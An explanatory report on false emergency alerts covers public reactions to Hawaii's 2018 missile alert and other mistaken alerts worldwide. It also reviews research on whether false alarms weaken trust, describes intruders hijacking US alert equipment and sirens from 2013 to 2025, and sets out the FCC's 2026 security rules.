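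This evidence is enough to reject the claim of widespread panic, though some disorder could have gone unnoticed. No study used a random sample of the people who were in Hawaii that morning. Surveys and interviews depend on memory, and people who have since learned that there was no missile may remember being calmer or more sceptical than they were. Someone who abandoned a companion is unlikely to admit it. Sceptics of mass panic have been right more often than the headlines, as the disputed panic over the 1938 *War of the Worlds* broadcast suggests, but they too rely on what people chose to report.

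The circumstances also favoured calm. The alert arrived early on a Saturday, when many people were at home or in a hotel, and it covered the whole state, so nobody had an obvious place to flee to. People might react less calmly to a false warning in a packed stadium or a district with one road out.

### How long the anxiety lasted

Silver and Nickolas Jones measured the fear over a longer period in an *American Psychologist* article (online 2019, print 2020). They analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it. They chose users who followed the accounts of local governments and radio stations, and who therefore probably lived in Hawaii. Unlike the CDC study, theirs had a mostly local sample and a baseline.

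Researchers measured anxiety by the share of tweets that contained words from a standard list, such as "afraid" or "worried". Warren (2019), in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*, reports that the share was around 3% in the weeks before the alert and jumped to about 8% on the day. It rose throughout the 38 minutes before the correction, which fits laboratory findings that anxiety grows as a threat gets closer. It fell after the correction but took about two days to settle.

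The pattern differed with how anxious people's tweets had been before the alert. Jones's 2018 dissertation, *A Big Social Media Data Approach to Studying the Psychological Impact*, which contains the same research, gives the figures. In the low-anxiety group, whose members had used no anxiety words in the earlier weeks, use of these words rose by 9.5% when the alert arrived and stayed high for 41 hours. In the medium group it rose by 5.6% and stayed high for 23 hours. In a small high-anxiety group it fell by 10.5%. These percentages appear to be percentage points.

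Jones and Silver suggest that a brush with death may have put the most anxious users' ordinary worries in perspective. The way the groups were selected could also explain part of the difference. Users selected because they had used no anxiety words could only go up, and those selected for using unusually many would probably have drifted back towards their normal level without any alert. The rise across the whole sample is more reliable evidence than the contrast between the groups.

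A word count does not distinguish someone who is still afraid from someone who tweets the next day about how afraid she was, so part of the two-day tail may be people recounting the event. Warren notes that some research casts doubt on whether emotional words reflect people's actual feelings, and that Twitter users do not represent the wider population.

There is less evidence about the alert's effects on health. In the UC Irvine release, Jones said lasting fear might lead to post-traumatic stress disorder, but the disorder cannot be diagnosed from tweets. Some of DeYoung's respondents described lingering symptoms associated with traumatic stress. The survey shows that such symptoms occurred but not how common they were, because respondents volunteered for it.

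### Trust and preparation afterwards

The alert immediately damaged trust, judging by what people said. Patrick Day, who had sprung out of bed when it arrived, told reporters that he "would have to think twice before acting on any future advisory". Some of DeYoung's respondents did not trust their local government to handle future emergencies. They also said they would be more likely to trust a tsunami warning than another missile warning, so the doubt may apply mainly to missile alerts. DeYoung noted that wider research on the cry-wolf effect has found that false alarms generally do not lead people to disregard later alerts. However, the researchers in Hawaii measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do if another warning arrived.

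DeYoung recommended sending official warnings through more channels to rebuild belief in them, because people had wanted several cues before they acted. The extra channels would also make a mistaken alert seem better confirmed.

The scare also prompted some people to prepare. Lisa Foxen, a social worker with two young children, said the best thing to come out of it was that her family made a plan. Many of the people Trivedi interviewed told her that the scare had pushed them to find out more. Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues looked for the same effect in *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert* (2019), a survey of 209 adults on Oahu, the island where Honolulu is, over six to eight weeks after the event. People who reported more anxiety were more likely to have made and practised an emergency plan, and to have encouraged friends to prepare.

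The survey cannot show whether the anxiety caused the planning, because conscientious people may both worry more and plan more. Qureshi and colleagues also used a convenience sample that was 71% women, and asked people after the event to recall how prepared they had been before it. Older residents tended to be better prepared than others both before and after the alert, but they were less likely to receive emergency alerts electronically. A correction sent only to phones could therefore miss older people who had heard the false warning from a neighbour or the television.

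## Other mistaken alerts, and whether false alarms weaken trust

Hawaii took 38 minutes to correct its false missile alert on the channels that had carried it. Other senders have taken from five minutes to nearly two hours. In the slowest case, in Ontario, the company that distributed the alert advised against sending a correction, partly because it feared that a second alarm would reduce public trust in the system. This is the supposed cry-wolf effect, in which people tend to ignore warnings after earlier ones proved false. Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is.

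### Stations that checked before they obeyed, 1971

On 20 February 1971, American radio and television stations received a mistaken teletype message activating the Emergency Broadcast System, the forerunner of EAS. All stations were supposed to air the alert and most were then supposed to stop broadcasting, according to the WTIC Alumni Site, which preserves the history of a Connecticut station.

The message included a code word that stations could check. An account published by the Goethe-Institut, by someone on duty at Channel 44 in Chicago, describes the check. A sealed red envelope held two words for each date, one to start an alert and one to end it. The starting word for that day was "hatefulness", and it matched the message. The station was then supposed to broadcast a prepared text sending viewers to WGN, the only Chicago-area station authorised to stay on the air, and sign off. Meanwhile,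 the station's engineer changed channels on a television set to see what other stations were doing.

The engineer was milling, or seeking confirmation before acting, just as the public does. The code word, like today's digital signatures, was evidence of where the message came from, but not of whether it was true. WTIC's staff established that the alert was an error and never switched to emergency programming. Some other stations obeyed the alert, according to a *Variety* report cited in Blakemore's article for History.com. These accounts are anecdotal and give no reliable estimate of the share of stations that responded each way.

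In 1971, a person at each station had to relay the message to the public. Their doubts contained the false alarm, but would also have delayed a real one. Equipment now relays most alerts automatically, so a mistake usually reaches the public before anyone can question it, and the damage depends more on the correction.

### Five minutes in Japan, 108 in Ontario

On 16 January 2018, three days after Hawaii's alert, Japan's public broadcaster NHK told users of its app and website that North Korea had probably launched a missile and that they should take cover. It sent the message at 6:55 p.m. and corrected it at 7:00, according to Bloomberg News' *Japan broadcaster joins Hawaii in issuing false missile alert* (2018). NHK also posted the alert on Twitter and deleted it after several minutes, the Associated Press reported. The alert did not air on NHK's television channels, but the evening news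 carried an apology. NHK blamed "a switching error" in a statement reprinted in iMediaEthics' *Japanese public broadcaster NHK tweets fake North Korean Missile alert*, and said it knew of no problems caused by the mistake.

Two years later, Emergency Management Ontario made a mistake that resembled the popular version of the Hawaii story. At each shift change, a duty officer logged in to the live alert system to check that it worked, logged out, and then practised sending an alert on a training system. At 7:23 a.m. on 12 January 2020, an officer who believed they had switched to the training system sent a ready-made message about the Pickering nuclear plant to radios, televisions and phones in Ontario.

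The Government of Ontario's review found many reasons why this mistake was easy to make. The two systems looked alike, shared a login and could be open at the same time, and they used identical message templates with no "exercise" label. The officer had joined about two months earlier, had missed part of the training because of a flood emergency, and was working a seventh day in a row.

Unlike the Hawaii officer, who believed the attack was real, the Ontario officer knew at once that the alert was wrong and phoned a supervisor within two minutes. Better software would therefore probably have prevented the Ontario false alarm, but it would have done little to speed up the correction, which took 108 minutes for other reasons.

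The agency had an "End Alert" procedure that covered alerts sent in error and required a message in the same format as the original. Nobody mentioned it that morning. Staff and managers spoke of retracting, cancelling or pulling down the alert, without agreeing on what these terms meant. The agency had no template for ending an alert, and most managers had no access to the system or training in it.

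Pelmorex, the private company that runs Canada's alert distribution system, told the agency's staff that the alert had expired and that they did not need to do anything more. It repeatedly advised against a second alert. Its employees later argued that a second interruption of phones and broadcasts undermined trust in the system, and the agency's staff recalled that the company was worried about "alert fatigue". By 7:54, Pelmorex had told the public about the mistake through The Weather Network, a television service it owns. The plant's operator, Ontario Power Generation, posted a denial on Twitter at 8:06.

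News of an unrelated, momentary power loss at the plant then confused senior officials. At 8:15 the deputy solicitor general said any further message would need approval from both the deputy and the communications staff. At 8:24 the Cabinet Office pointed out that other channels would reach fewer people than the first alert had. The deputy approved a text at 8:43, the minister's office asked for a small change at 8:48, and the second alert went out at 9:11.

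Trainees in Ontario brought up Hawaii's 2018 false alert during their course in November 2019, two months before Ontario's own mistake, but received no specific instructions on how to prevent or handle a similar one. The review found no evidence that the agency, Pelmorex or the system's governing council had changed anything because of Hawaii. After its own false alarm, the agency introduced separate logins for the live and test systems, required two officers for the daily test, labelled test messages clearly and adopted a procedure for sending an "end alert" message immediately. It also planned to ask the council to require two people to verify every live alert in Canada.

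### Seoul, Los Angeles and the Emirates

Seoul's alert of 31 May 2023 is harder to classify because it followed a real event, North Korea's launch of what it called a space vehicle. Sirens sounded in Seoul at 6:32 a.m., and at 6:41 the city sent a text telling people to prepare to evacuate, with children and older people going first. At 7:03 the interior ministry called the alert a false alarm in its own message, and at 7:25 the city announced that it had lifted the alert, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City "Boundary Alert Issuance, A Natural Procedure in Emergencies"*.

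The dispute was over an instruction that "areas not receiving the alert" should issue one themselves. City officials thought this included Seoul. The ministry said it meant only the parts of two townships, Baengnyeong and Daecheong, that the alert had not reached, according to Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City-Ministry of the Interior 'Passing the Buck'* (2023). BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Seoul's mayor, Oh Se-hoon, apologised for the confusion but told reporters that the message "may have been an overreaction", not an error.

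The city's text did not explain why people should prepare to leave or where they should go. Office workers shared screenshots of a Japanese alert to Okinawa that had arrived ten minutes earlier and gave both a reason and a destination, according to The Korea Times (2023). People in Seoul asked on Twitter where the shelters were, as people in Hawaii had done. The ministry's message made things worse in one respect by giving residents a second official text that contradicted the first. The government promised to put more exact information in its alerts.

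On 9 January 2025, during a week of severe wildfires, Los Angeles County meant to warn residents near the Kenneth Fire, in the Calabasas and Agoura Hills areas, to be ready to evacuate. At 3:56 p.m. the warning went to the whole county instead, and nearly 10 million people received it. The county's software, made by Genasys, had failed to upload the map of the target area to the phone alert system and did not warn staff that the map was missing. Genasys blamed a network disruption, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025).

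The wording made the error worse because the alert gave the location only as "for your area", so a reader 30 miles from the fire could not tell that it was meant for someone else. Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025) reported that people could not open the county web page given in the text, probably because so many tried at once. Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds. A message telling people to disregard it followed about 20 minutes later.

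Some phones then kept receiving old alerts for days. Overnight, county staff wrote in an email that all their efforts to stop the repeats "have been unsuccessful", Good Morning America reported. In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early explanation that mobile equipment was releasing stored messages as power returned. Garcia's report the next month rejected downed towers as the cause and blamed overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of a unique identifier for each message. The county's software now tells users when an alert is about to go county-wide, and its templates include the date and time, which should at least help people recognise an old message.

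Much less is public about the false alerts that residents of the United Arab Emirates received on the evening of 26 June 2026. According to Lacsina's *False emergency alerts in UAE traced to technical malfunction*, the country's emergency authority blamed a technical fault in its early warning system, said it had identified the problem shortly afterwards, and apologised. The report does not include the number of recipients or a correction time. Both would be useful to know because the country's air defences had intercepted real missiles and drones, so residents had good reason to take the alerts seriously.

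### Why some corrections were quicker

The table gives correction times in minutes from the false phone or online message.

| Event | Cause | First denial | Same-channel correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHK, 2018 | Switching error | 5 | 5, apparently |
| Ontario, 2020 | Live system mistaken for the training system | 31 at most (The Weather Network); 43 (plant operator) | 108 |
| Seoul, 2023 | Disputed reading of an instruction | 22 (ministry) | 22 (ministry); 44 (city) |
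| Los Angeles, 2025 | Software lost the target area | About 22 | About 22 |
| UAE, 2026 | Technical fault | Not stated | Not stated |

The difference in correction times had little to do with how quickly staff noticed the mistake. Ontario's officer knew immediately, and Hawaii's agency knew within two minutes. NHK corrected its mistake quickly because it controlled the app and website, and because newsrooms routinely correct errors. Its job was also easier than a government agency's, since nobody had to decide whether to set off millions of phones again.

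Los Angeles had staffed its emergency operations centre since 7 January, with a team dedicated to alerts. The team could cancel the message in under three minutes because cancelling took a single step in the software. The correction took longer, presumably because someone had to write it, target the right area and send it as a new alert. Seoul's first correction came from a different body, which spared officials from having to admit their own mistake but left the city and the ministry arguing in public.

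Ontario could technically have corrected its alert within minutes, but no officer knew they were allowed to do so, and no text was ready to send. Each additional person staff consulted added another opinion about whether a second alert was wise.

### Do people stop listening?

Pelmorex's worry has a long history. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites *Cry Wolf* (1984), in which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported laboratory experiments on false alarms. He threatened volunteers with an electric shock, called off the threat, and then threatened them again. The second threat frightened them less. But the volunteers could do little except wait. A person who hears a siren can still look outside, phone a neighbour or go to the basement, so being less afraid does not necessarily make them less likely to act.

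Most of the real-world evidence comes from American tornado warnings, because there are many of them and about three-quarters turn out to be false. Researchers use the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings with no tornado.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, a substantial cry-wolf effect. They studied tornadoes from 1986 onwards and allowed for other influences, such as tornado strength and the length of the warning. Deaths and injuries are a better measure than survey answers, but the method cannot show that the victims had ignored a warning.

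For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people in 17 places, mostly soon after a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. Yet these people were mostly unaware that their ratio was high. Almost 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual ratio was above 50% in most places, and a county's actual ratio did not predict what its residents thought it was.

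In the same year, Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, and that people who trusted it less had weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. This supports the cry-wolf effect, although it concerns hypothetical tornadoes.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, then found no such effect in the south-eastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most people. They surveyed about 4,000 residents of 12 states in 2016 and matched their postcodes to official records. The actual false alarm ratio in the respondents' counties averaged about 87%, and it did not predict whether they had taken action after a warning. Respondents who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. The odds of having acted were roughly 1% higher for each extra point on a 100-point scale.

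| Study | Measure of false alarms | Measure of response | Cry-wolf effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | Yes |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action after a recent event | Yes |
| Ripberger and colleagues | False alarms and missed events | Trust and intended action | Yes |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | Reported action | None found |
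| Lim and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Reported action | Slightly the opposite |

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between actual and perceived false alarms. Nobody announces that a tornado warning was false, so people judge from what they notice. Someone who hears a warning and sees heavy hail may count it as correct even if no tornado touched down. Among Trainor's respondents, 41% described a false alarm as an event that did not happen as predicted, and 35% as a warning issued without good reason. Smaller groups thought of siren tests or faulty equipment, and a few denied that false alarms existed.

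Lim and colleagues' question was also loosely worded. Half the sample rated how frequent false alarms were from 0 to 100, and the other half rated their agreement that false alarms "occur frequently". The first group's average answer was 39, which the researchers treat as an estimate that 39% of warnings are false, but a respondent could easily have meant "fairly often". The gap between 39 and 87 therefore probably exaggerates how wrong people were.

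Reverse causation may explain their surprising result for perceived false alarms. A person who goes to the basement at every warning has more wasted trips to remember, so taking shelter could make false alarms seem more common. But a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter, so the link does not seem to be consistent across studies.

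The null result for the actual ratio has its own weakness. Nearly a third of the sample lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, and most of the rest lived in counties with high ratios. A survey can hardly detect the effect of frequent false alarms if almost everyone in it has had them. Simmons and Sutter compared places across the country over many years, which gave them more variation. However, counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties, and if residents don't know their county's ratio, it is unclear how the ratio could be changing their behaviour.

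The studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably reduce the response somewhat, but that people forgive more of them than officials expect. When Lim and colleagues asked how a false alarm would affect them, 44% of respondents said they would be more critical of future warnings, while 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Many evidently agreed with both. People also reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

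False missile and nuclear alerts may have different effects from false tornado warnings. When a tornado warning proves false, there was usually still a real storm that residents could see. Hawaii and Ontario sent their alerts when there was no danger, and many people would consider them unjustified. Each was also a single, very frightening mistake, while tornado research measures the effect of many mild ones. Neither place has since had a comparable real emergency that would show whether residents responded less.

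Repeated mistakes may be more harmful. In Carnation, Washington, where a dam-failure siren has gone off falsely many times, a resident named Becker told Nautilus that if it sounded again she "would have waited to try to figure out whether it was real". She recognised that this milling might use up time she didn't have. After the second wave of false alarms in Los Angeles, the county's emergency management director, Kevin McGowan, asked residents not to disable emergency messages on their phones, according to LAist's *LA County has some answers*. Surveys of how people respond to warnings can easily miss this harm, because someone who has turned alerts off doesn't receive the next one.

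Officials' belief in the cry-wolf effect can also do harm. ProPublica found that some emergency managers hold back alerts because they fear wearying the public, and that others have seen colleagues lose their jobs over disasters that fizzled. It cites the July 2025 floods in Texas, when Kerr County failed to warn people adequately. A document from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) weighs warning fatigue against the harm from missed alerts. It recommends a higher threshold for warnings, openness about uncertainty and, where needed, a clear explanation of why a false alarm happened.

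On this evidence, Pelmorex gave poor advice in 2020. A second alert might have annoyed people, but withholding it left many of them believing for longer that there had been a nuclear accident. The studies give no reason to think that a prompt correction does more damage than an uncorrected false alarm.

### A real test mistaken for a secret warning

In November 2026 some Americans mistook a routine national test of EAS for a sign of disaster. FEMA and the FCC had announced in September that they would hold the test on 17 November, and federal rules require one at least every three years. By the time it took place, social media posts were presenting it as evidence that the government was preparing people for a catastrophe. Some TikTok videos predicted a 90-day national blackout starting on the day of the test and told viewers to stock up on food, water and medicine.

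Events unrelated to the test made the rumour more plausible, according to *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026). Microsoft services failed from 12 to 14 November, and on the 13th the aviation regulator briefly stopped flights nationwide because of a contractor's work on a router. Several banks had technical trouble the day before the test. Someone also altered footage of President Trump's 9 November news conference so that he seemed to announce a blackout. The account that shared the footage was also urging people to buy cryptocurrency.

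FEMA replied on Facebook that it loved "a good fan theory" but that "there is no secret emergency happening here". The joke may have suited people who were merely curious, but it would have done little to reassure anyone who already believed the government was hiding something, since they would expect a denial. Vice President JD Vance and the homeland security secretary also told people they did not need to stockpile.

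It is unclear how many people believed the rumour. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, warned Watford against treating viral posts as evidence of a change in public belief, because most such theories fade as news coverage does. A post can also spread widely because people are mocking it.

FEMA's announcement of the test gave anyone who wanted to predict a disaster an exact date on which something alarming was sure to appear on every television. But an unannounced test could have frightened far more people than the rumour did.

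## Hijacked warning equipment in the United States, 2013 to 2025

The false alarms in Hawaii and Ontario came from officers authorized to send alerts. Intruders have also sent Americans false warnings by breaking into equipment at television stations, a cable company, several radio stations and a city's siren network. They often got in through basic weaknesses, such as unchanged factory passwords. Many of them revealed the hoax with jokes, obscenities or plugs for their social media accounts, which probably limited the harm more than any safeguard did.

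### Zombies on television, 2013

On 11 February 2013, a false alert interrupted programmes on KRTV, a television station in Great Falls, Montana, and on a local channel of the CW network. A warning for several Montana counties scrolled across the screen while a man's voice said that corpses had climbed out of their graves and were attacking people.

KRTV pulled the alert and told viewers, on air and online, that it had not sent the message and that there was no emergency (TheBlaze, 2013). The station could correct the alert quickly on the same channel because it controlled that channel. At least four people phoned the police to ask about the alert. A police spokesman said "we didn't get any serious calls on it", according to a news report reposted by the blog mdbollard (2013). Some callers jokingly asked whether guns would work against zombies.

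The intruders had also reached other stations. The head of the Montana Broadcasters Association counted about ten in five states (Beall, *Police say Mont. TV zombie hoax likely linked to others*, 2013). Two of them, WNMU and WBUP, were in Michigan, and investigators traced the source overseas (WBOI, *'Zombie Alert' Also Aired In Michigan; Hacking Traced To Overseas Source*, 2013).

A congressional staff report later exaggerated the incident, saying hackers had broken into "the national Emergency Broadcast System", operated by the FCC. CommLawBlog's *Congressional staff report resurrects zombie event, with embellishments* criticised this account. EAS had replaced that system years earlier, and the intruders had got into equipment at individual stations. The staff report counted the incident as a federal lapse, but no federal agency ran the equipment. Thousands of owners each had to secure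 their own, and the FCC spent the next 13 years trying to persuade them to do it.

### Dallas's sirens, 2017

At 11:42 p.m. on Friday 7 April 2017, all 156 of Dallas's outdoor warning sirens went off. They sounded about 15 times, for 90 seconds each, before officials shut the system down at 1:17 a.m., according to *Not so silent night* (Stengle, 2017).

Dallas uses the sirens mostly for tornadoes and other severe weather, to send people indoors to find out more. There was no storm that night, and residents could not tell from the sound why the sirens were on. SecurityWeek reported that some worried about reprisals for recent US military action in Syria. According to *Hackers Set Off Emergency Sirens Across Dallas* (Morris, 2017), many 911 callers reportedly feared a violent attack. Others guessed on Twitter that someone had hacked the sirens, and joked about it.

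Dallas took about 4,400 emergency calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., roughly twice what it usually gets in a whole night. About 800 came in the 15 minutes after midnight, and the longest wait was six minutes. The city's 911 service coped better than Honolulu's did during the missile alert the following year, but people with real emergencies still had to wait behind callers asking about the noise.

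Staff tried to silence the sirens in the normal way, but the intruder kept sending new commands to sound them. A City of Dallas council paper (2017) describes a "complete loss of control over the system", which ended only when staff disconnected it entirely.

The city issued a statement about an hour before the noise stopped, according to Central Track (2017). KERA (2017) reported that the city first called the incident a "system malfunction" and confirmed the hack on Saturday. If the overnight statement blamed a malfunction, the city first denied an emergency roughly 35 minutes after the sirens began. The wrong diagnosis did little harm, since either explanation meant there was no danger. The city could not use the sirens to correct the false alarm, because sirens carry no words.

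While the sirens were disconnected, Dallas could not have used them to warn of a tornado. They were working again by Monday, and by then the city had added encryption, according to City of Dallas' *City Manager update on outdoor warning siren system* (2017), and had started looking for weaknesses in its water, flood-warning and emergency dispatch systems. The council paper sought up to $100,000 more for siren security. Officials said the intruder had used radio signals, and a data security expert, Murat Kantarcioglu, told My9NJ's *Radio signals used to set off Dallas tornado sirens* that the system seemed to have lacked basic safeguards.

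In 2018, sirens in Genesee County, Michigan, sounded falsely for the third time in about a month, and officials who had blamed a malfunction changed their minds after studying the tones, according to WKAR's *Officials* (2018). Later, someone hacked and set off the sirens shared by two Dallas suburbs, DeSoto and Lancaster. The suburbs switched the sirens off and advised residents to sign up for phone and email alerts, according to StateScoop's *Tornado sirens in Dallas suburbs deactivated after being hacked and set off*.

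### A radiological warning on cable, 2020

The most believable false message appeared on televisions in Jefferson County, Washington, at about 8:30 p.m. on 20 February 2020 and announced a "Radiological Hazard Warning" for the whole state. An intruder had sent it through the alert system of a cable company, Wave Broadband, and it reached about 3,000 customers, according to the Peninsula Daily News.

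Susan Fox, a viewer in Port Townsend, told the Port Townsend Leader that the message frightened her and made her think of something like a nuclear strike. Another viewer, Yvonne Urmston, told KIRO 7 that it was "pretty scary". A second message arrived about five minutes later, and two more followed. One suggested that administrators change their passwords, and another mentioned a channel on Twitch, a video game streaming site. Urmston heard rap music instead of the alert sound. The later messages gave viewers much more reason to doubt the first one, and by the end few can have thought that the government had sent them.

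The county's 911 centre wrote on Facebook that the message "appears to be an error" and asked people not to call about it, according to O'Gara (2020). The county's emergency office sent a text alert with similar wording, The Chronicle reported. Both messages were useful, but neither appeared on the screens where people had seen the warning. "Appears to be an error" is also weaker than a statement that there is no radiation. The next day, the emergency office issued a press release stating that there was no danger.

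A leftover message later aired again on Wave's system. The company told the Port Townsend Leader that it was working with "the appropriate authorities", but the sheriff, the city police and the county's emergency office all said they were not investigating. KIRO 7 had earlier reported that sheriff's deputies were investigating.

### Equipment that owners could not update

In April 2020, two months after the Washington hijack, the FCC emailed broadcasters and cable companies to urge them to install security updates on their alert equipment, but many did not. In August 2022, Ken Pyle, a researcher at the security firm CYBIR, was due to speak at DEF CON, a hackers' conference, about weaknesses in the units that stations use to receive and send EAS alerts. FEMA's *Emergency Alert System Vulnerability* (2022) warned that an intruder could use outdated units to issue alerts over television, radio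 and cable, and confirmed that Pyle had demonstrated this. The FCC repeated the warning four days later. A FEMA spokesperson told The Record (2022) that the problem did not affect phone alerts.

Both agencies urged owners to update their software, but updating could not fully solve the problem for some of them. The manufacturer, Digital Alert Systems, said it had released fixes in 2019. Many older models apparently could not run the new software version that included them, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Pyle said some of the flaws had no fix, SecurityWeek reported. *Digital Alert Systems DASDEC* (2022), an advisory from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, partly supports his claim, since it listed one flaw as affecting every version.

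### Hijacked radio stations, 2025

In 2025, intruders mostly targeted the studio-transmitter link, which carries a station's programmes from its studio to its transmitter, rather than the alert units. Many stations send this audio over the internet. According to the Michigan Association of Broadcasters (2025), the intruders found links that owners had not secured properly, often devices made by Barix, and set them to play audio they chose.

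Hijackers have taken over radio stations' audio since at least 2016, when they seized an FM station in Colorado. Radio & Television Business Report's *Barix Addresses A Long String Of Audio Feed Seizes* lists further cases in 2017. Several small stations lost control of their audio around Labor Day, September 1, 2025, and two larger stations did in November.

On 19 November, a hijacked backup feed for the public radio network Radio IQ began to play a loop of false alert tones and a racist song in Richmond, Virginia. A sensor at the station switched to the backup whenever the main feed fell silent, so a stretch of silence put the loop on air, and an engineer had to switch the station back by hand. Listeners raised the alarm, and some sent in recordings that the station passed to investigators, according to WVTF's *Richmond Audio Hack* (2025).

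Four days later, similar audio replaced a live American football game on KFNC, a sports station in Houston. The station was running on backup equipment because a power cut had damaged equipment at its transmitter site the day before. Staff shut off the hijacked feed and restored the game within the hour, as Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reported. At about 4:30 p.m., before the problem was fixed, the station posted on X that its signal "had been hacked" and thanked the people who had alerted it, according to Talkers' *Gow Communications' KFNC, Houston Hacked; Racist Content Broadcast*.

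In both cities the intruder got in through backup equipment, which engineers presumably check less often than the main system. Backups also come on during power cuts and other failures, when listeners may be relying on the radio for news of a storm. A calm, plausible false warning at such a time could do far more damage than a racist song during a football game.

Later that month the FCC issued a public notice urging stations to install updates, replace default passwords, put their equipment behind firewalls and check their logs for intruders. The FCC's 2026 order dates the notice to 23 November, the day of the Houston hijack. But Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts* dates it to a Wednesday, which would be the 26th, and WVTF later placed it just before Thanksgiving.

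Hijackings continued after the notice. In February 2026 someone put an offensive message on the text display of WFSQ, a classical music station in Florida, and other stations seemed to have the same problem, according to WFSU's *WFSQ has been hacked* (2026). The message appeared on car and digital radios, without alert tones. Engineers moved the station to low power while they worked on the problem.

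### Real alert tones in ordinary programmes

Producers sometimes broadcast alert tones on purpose to make a programme more dramatic. An EAS alert begins with coded tones that stations in the daisy chain monitor for, followed by the attention signal, the long two-tone sound that listeners recognise. Using either without good reason makes people take real warnings less seriously. If a drama or advertisement includes a working set of codes, another station's equipment could also treat it as an alert and relay it.

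Federal rules forbid broadcasters to transmit Emergency Alert System (EAS) codes or the attention signal, real or imitated, except in real emergencies, authorised tests and certain public service announcements. The ban covers factual programmes too. In May 2023 American Public Media Group distributed a BBC documentary about a huge tornado to hundreds of public radio outlets. The documentary contained EAS tones and parts of a tornado warning from the government's weather radio service, and a listener who tuned in halfway through could easily have mistaken it for a live warning. The company agreed to pay $86,400, according to Radio Online's *APMG to Pay $86K Over Unauthorized EAS Tone Broadcasts*. In a separate case, a multinational company that owns a broadcast network agreed to a penalty of $244,952, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025).

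Fines like these give media companies a good reason to check their programmes, but they are unlikely to deter hijackers, who are hard to identify. The fines also worry broadcasters whose equipment is hijacked. In its November notice, the FCC reminded stations that unauthorised tones break its rules, TechInformed reported. Some broadcasters had already told the FCC that strict security rules could leave them liable for being hacked.

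### From a broad plan to three rules

The FCC first tried to make security compulsory in October 2022. It proposed requiring broadcasters, cable companies and mobile carriers to write plans for managing cybersecurity risks, certify them every year and report break-ins. Mobile carriers would also have had to send phones enough information to confirm that an alert was valid, according to TV Tech's *FCC Proposes New Security Rules for Emergency Alerts*. The FCC's chair at the time, Jessica Rosenworcel, later circulated draft final rules that kept the risk plans, but the commission never adopted the rules.

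Small stations objected to the cost. The FCC had estimated 10 hours of work a year for each participant, or $21 million across the industry. National Public Radio replied that the true figure was at least ten times higher, since a station manager would need many hours just to understand the framework. REC Networks, which speaks for small broadcasters, asked for simple rules about passwords and network settings instead.

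In June 2026 the FCC dropped the 2022 plan and adopted three narrower requirements. The Federal Register (2026), which published them in July, gave their effective date as 29 September 2026:

- Stations must replace default passwords with strong ones before using the equipment, and change any password that they think an intruder has learned.
- They must promptly test and install manufacturers' security updates.
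- They must use a firewall or a similar barrier so that only authorised people and devices can manage the equipment remotely.

The rules cover the studio-transmitter link as well as the alert unit. NCTA, the cable industry's trade body, had wanted to limit them to alert units, which would have left out the devices the 2025 hijackers used. The rules do not cover sirens, which belong to cities and counties, so they would not have helped Dallas.

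The FCC now estimates that the safeguards will cost no more than $26 million a year, or about $1,000 per participant. The NAB (2026), the main broadcasters' association, called them reasonable. It had earlier argued that the FCC should contact the stations with outdated equipment instead of regulating all of them. The FCC answered that it could not inspect thousands of stations one by one, and that years of notices and workshops had not stopped the attacks.

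The FCC declined to require reports of break-ins because another federal agency is writing reporting rules for critical infrastructure. Stations must still tell the FCC when they know they have aired a false alert, but it may never learn of a break-in if the intruder broadcasts nothing.

### Why small stations are still exposed

Many small stations have almost no money for computer security. Nonprofit groups, towns and churches run a large share of them. The transmitter is often miles from the studio, and staff manage it over the internet. Some owners bought used alert units, which can come with old software and the previous owner's settings. Aaron Read, a radio engineer, told the FCC that some owners do not know about the risk, while others do not care and are "gambling that the FCC will never actually enforce any rules against them".

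During the October 2023 national test, about 23% of alert units either ran outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates. The FCC's new rules require stations to install updates when manufacturers release them, but not to replace equipment that has reached the end of its life, because the FCC reasoned that this might be too complicated for some stations. A station with an obsolete unit can therefore comply with the update rule without fixing the unit's known flaws. The firewall rule should still keep most intruders out if the owner sets up the firewall correctly.

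The FCC rejected calls to exempt small stations, which are often easier targets than large ones. Stations relay alerts to one another in a daisy chain, so other stations also have an interest in the security of small ones.

Stations must currently use purpose-built, certified alert hardware. In 2025 the NAB asked the FCC to let them run the alert functions as software instead, and the FCC proposed this change in June 2026. With software, engineers could install fixes remotely without taking a unit out of service, though a small station would still need someone to install them.

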